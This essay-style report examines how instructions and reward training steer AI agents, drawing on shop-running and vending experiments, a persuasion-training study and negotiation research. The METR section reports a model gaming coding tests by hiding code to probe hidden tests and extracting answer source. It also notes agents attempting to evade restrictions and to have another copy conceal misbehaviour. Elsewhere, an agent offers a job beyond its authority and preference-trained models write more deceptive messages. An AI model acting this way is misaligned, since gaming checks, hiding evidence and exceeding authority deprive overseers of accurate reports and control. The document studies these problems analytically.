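where $x$ is an instruction, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the model and $R$ the score. A manager's instruction enters only as $x$. If she writes "maximise profit", profit does not become the objective, as it would if she put it into a recommender's formula. She gets whatever response training on $R$ has made likely after those words. The score is itself a proxy, such as users' ratings, which probably helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, or the number of tests a program passes. A model may therefore interpret an instruction correctly and still act on something else.

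### Told to make a profit

The AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems for safety, gave an agent little more than a goal in a test at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop run by a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout, and Claudius had to keep it stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, according to Anthropic's announcement of the project. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the instructions, under which Claudius was to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

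Claudius gave discounts indiscriminately, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and lost money overall. A literal profit-maximiser would have sold below cost only if that brought in more money later. Claudius's failure is the reverse of the click-bait problem, because it gave too little weight to its assigned goal and too much to pleasing customers, which nobody had asked it to put first. Anthropic suspects that the model's training to be helpful led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. That explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody ran the same shop with a model trained differently.

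In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and prompted it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers this required procedure one of the most effective changes. But it made several changes at once, and its staff were getting tired of asking for discounts, so it's hard to tell how much the procedure helped.

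Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent that set sales targets and approved financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. However, the manager refused just over 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part. Counting only discounts would therefore have made the manager look very successful. The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

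Instructions can also fail because an agent loses track of its situation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents behave coherently over long periods by having them run a simulated vending business built by Andon Labs. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well. In its shortest run, it was unable to stock the machine, searched for a support team that did not exist, warned imaginary executives of collapse and announced that the business had closed. When fees continued, it sent an emergency email complaining about them. The model and the job were the same in both runs, so a manager who had watched only the best one would have learned little about the risk.

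Newer agents still find this kind of work hard. In *AutoVend* (2026), they manage a network of vending machines, where every restocking visit costs money and goods in the warehouse can't be sold until someone puts them on a shelf. Four of the five agents did worse than a rule-based method of inventory control. A company could reasonably use a formula to decide when to restock and an agent to correspond with suppliers.

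### Tuned to win customers

Besides instructing a model, a company can retrain it on business results, which changes the model's objective. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this affects accuracy. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

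The instructions required accuracy throughout. The sales agent, for example, had to encourage people to buy "while staying true to the provided description". The training score depended on what the audience preferred and had no separate term for accuracy.

GPT-4o then checked the sales messages for unfair or deceptive claims, and the messages from the other two tasks for figures that were not in the source material. The results for text feedback were as follows.

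| Model and task | Contests won against its untrained version | Problem messages before | Problem messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The clearest change was in Qwen's social media posts. The number with unsupported figures rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the article had reported at least 78. But Llama's posts became more accurate, and it produced about three more misleading sales pitches per 1,024, a smaller change than the difference between repeated runs of the check before training.

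The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from the simpler training method and the second from text feedback. The trained model also won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one, and the abstract presents the 6.3 points above an even split as an increase in sales.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education and income instead of short biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased again on average, but unsupported figures in campaign statements did not. They also asked real people to compare pairs of sales pitches by Llama, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices. The training therefore made the pitches more appealing to people too, though this doesn't show that people preferred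 them because of false claims.

Instructing the models to be truthful did not reliably cancel the effect of rewarding them for something else. El and Zou suggest running checks like theirs during training to suppress the problems those checks detect, but warn that no single check can catch every kind of problem. When they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

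### Passing the test without doing the task

More capable models can find ways to score well that their testers did not intend. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

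METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

The measured horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four attempts where it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are left out and 70% if they count as successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and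 counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

These attempts are good evidence that a capable model can still pursue a score at the expense of the intended task. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation where the task explicitly ruled out a strategy. The 2016 article warned about aims that people forget to state, but a model may also give too little weight to a stated rule. METR does not establish how the model's training produced this behaviour, but it thinks the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so better instructions may reduce the problem. In 2026 developers also disclosed cases of agents exceeding their authorisation. The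 incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get round restrictions and to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR had little reason to exaggerate in OpenAI's favour, since the finding is unflattering to the model.

### How much the instructions matter

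Two managers can give the same agent the same task and get very different results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle for them over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. At $20,500, for example, the seller would gain $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. Without a deal, neither would gain anything.

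Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and one for selling, could rehearse both as often as they liked, and earned a bigger bonus the more their agents gained. Everyone therefore had the same goal, so differences in taste should not have affected the results. For comparison, people also negotiated over the same car themselves in real time.

The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated for themselves. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no access to this information. The text of the instructions, converted into a list of numbers called an embedding, explained 63%. Embeddings are usually long, and a statistical model with so many predictors can fit chance patterns, so the true share may be lower. Using better language models made little difference.

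Imas and colleagues compare such an instruction to an incomplete contract. An employer can at least offer an employee a bonus for the right outcome, but the person instructing an agent doesn't set its underlying objective, can't inspect it, and has to rely on words. They call the resulting danger "specification hazard" and the skill of getting an agent to serve one's own aims "machine fluency".

Fluent users may benefit partly from noticing failures, which they can often then correct. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), more fluent users succeeded more often but also had more failures that they could see. Both patterns remained after adjusting for conversation length and task complexity. The data are correlational, so they don't show that training people to write better instructions would have the same effect.

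MIT Sloan reports on an international contest in February 2025 in which participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones. A purchasing manager who adds "be ruthless" to a prompt to get a lower price may therefore end up with a worse deal.

The choice of model can matter when the two sides are unequal. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes research in which weaker selling agents made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equals. This is compatible with the Camry result if a better model helps mainly when the other side does not have it too, though the two studies also used different tasks.

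A person whose agent gets worse deals might never find out. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style, and their answers became instructions for an agent that traded for each of them. The agents worked in four parallel markets, two using only Opus and two mixing it with Haiku, a smaller model. Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* reports that the models differed in their results but users did not notice when they had done worse. A manager who wants to know whether her agent gets good prices should therefore check a few purchases against independent quotes rather than rely on her own satisfaction.

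### Where people expect a model to succeed

Luca and colleagues wrote that people treat an algorithm like an employee or colleague. Part of that habit is assuming that someone who does one thing well will do related things well. A new assistant who can explain a complicated supply contract can probably also add up the prices in it, so most managers would not check the sum. But a language model that explains the contract well may still get the sum wrong.

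Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people who have seen what a model gets right or wrong judge where else it will succeed. They collected 19,000 examples of these judgements across 79 tasks. The judgements were consistent enough for software to predict, but they did not match the models' actual strengths. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

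A better model can do more harm if people trust it with more tasks. In an invented example, people trust a weak model with 30 of 100 tasks, and it gets 1 wrong. A strong model impresses them, so they trust it with 90, and it gets 10 wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Net value if an error costs $1 | Net value if an error costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 29 | 1 | $28 | $19 |
| Strong model | 80 | 10 | $70 | −$20 |

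Each right answer is worth $1. The strong model is much more useful when errors cost little, but it loses money when they cost a lot, because people trusted it more quickly than its reliability justified. With more realistic expectations, they would not have given it some of the tasks it got wrong.

This partly supports the 2016 claim. People do extrapolate from a few results, as they would with a new colleague, and this can mislead them. But their mistake is about competence, whereas Luca and colleagues mainly worried that people expect an algorithm to share their unspoken aims. Mullainathan worked on both publications, so they are not fully independent, though the later one has its own data. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer model could have fewer surprising gaps in ability, or people could trust it with so much more that the gaps do as much damage.

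### A purchasing instruction, step by step

Suppose an office manager tells an agent, "Buy 40 desk chairs as cheaply as possible." The agent finds four offers.

| Offer | Price per chair | Total | Guarantee | Delivery | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150 | $6,000 | 1 year | 28 November | Approved |
| B | $170 | $6,800 | 1 year | 18 November | Approved |
| C | $182 | $7,280 | 5 years | 15 November | Approved |
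| D | $140 | $5,600 | 5 years | 12 November | Unknown, wants full payment in advance |

A language model would probably infer that the chairs should be full-sized and fit to sit on. It can't infer that the office opens on 20 November or that the finance department has a list of approved suppliers, because those facts are in the manager's head or in files the agent hasn't seen. If the agent follows the request as written, it buys from D.

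The manager first adds limits. The chairs must arrive by 20 November, come from an approved supplier and cost no more than $8,000 in total. These limits rule out A and D, and the agent buys B.

She then adds that she would pay up to $15 more per chair for a five-year guarantee. C costs $12 more than B, so the agent should now choose C. If she had written only "prefer a longer guarantee", the agent could have paid $2 extra or $60. None of the agent studies above tested whether numerical priorities improve purchases. The reason for using them is the same as for weights in any objective, and the manager can at least check whether the agent followed them.

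The limits have also hidden something she might want to know, which is that D would save $1,680 compared with C. If D's supplier took the money and disappeared, the company would lose $5,600. The offer is worth accepting only if the probability $q$ of that happening satisfies

$$(1-q)\times 1{,}680>q\times 5{,}600$$

so $q$ must be below about 23%. The manager may be able to settle this with a phone call to someone who has used the supplier. She therefore needs a rule for when the agent should ask her.

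It is worth asking the user a question when the chance that she would decide differently, multiplied by the cost of getting it wrong, exceeds the cost of interrupting her. If a question takes $5 of her time, even a 1% risk of losing $5,600 justifies it, since the expected loss is $56. A 10% chance of choosing a shade of grey that bothers her doesn't justify it if she values the harm at $20, since the expected loss is $2.

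An agent told to "ask if you are unsure" might not recognise the cases that matter. In Project Vend, an employee proposed that Claudius agree in advance on a price for onions it would buy in January. Neither Claudius nor its manager agent objected, and they were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee work as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire. Rules based on visible facts, such as a new supplier, payment in advance or any contract of employment, are harder to write but would have a better chance of catching such cases.

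The full instruction might read:

> Buy 40 new desk chairs from approved suppliers, delivered by 20 November, for no more than $8,000 including delivery. Choose the cheapest offer that meets these conditions, but treat a five-year guarantee as worth $15 a chair. Confirm the price and delivery date with the supplier before you commit to anything. Show me any offer from another supplier that would save more than $500. Ask me before you pay in advance or agree to anything that continues after delivery. If no offer meets the conditions, tell me which condition is the problem and wait for my answer.

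The line about confirming prices and dates has the best support, because a similar procedure seems to have helped in Project Vend, though there was no controlled comparison. The rules on when to ask rest on individual incidents. The last line addresses the risk that an agent under pressure to finish the job could relax a condition without saying so, much as GPT-5.6 Sol got round the rules of some tasks it was supposed to solve.

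A limit that would be expensive to break should also be enforced by something other than the instruction. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so it had to go through a person for every purchase. The office manager could issue a payment card with an $8,000 limit that works only with approved suppliers. Then the agent could not pay D even if it misread the instruction or gave it too little weight. She should not rely on the agent's account of why it chose an offer, because the reasons a model gives can leave out what influenced it.

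Before using the instruction for real purchases, she can test it on ten past ones where she knows what she would have wanted. She should run each test several times, because the same agent can behave differently between runs. She should then compare the results with those of the one-line request. If the longer version does no better, she can drop the lines that make no difference. Some tests should include an offer like D, so that she can count how often the agent tries to pay without asking.
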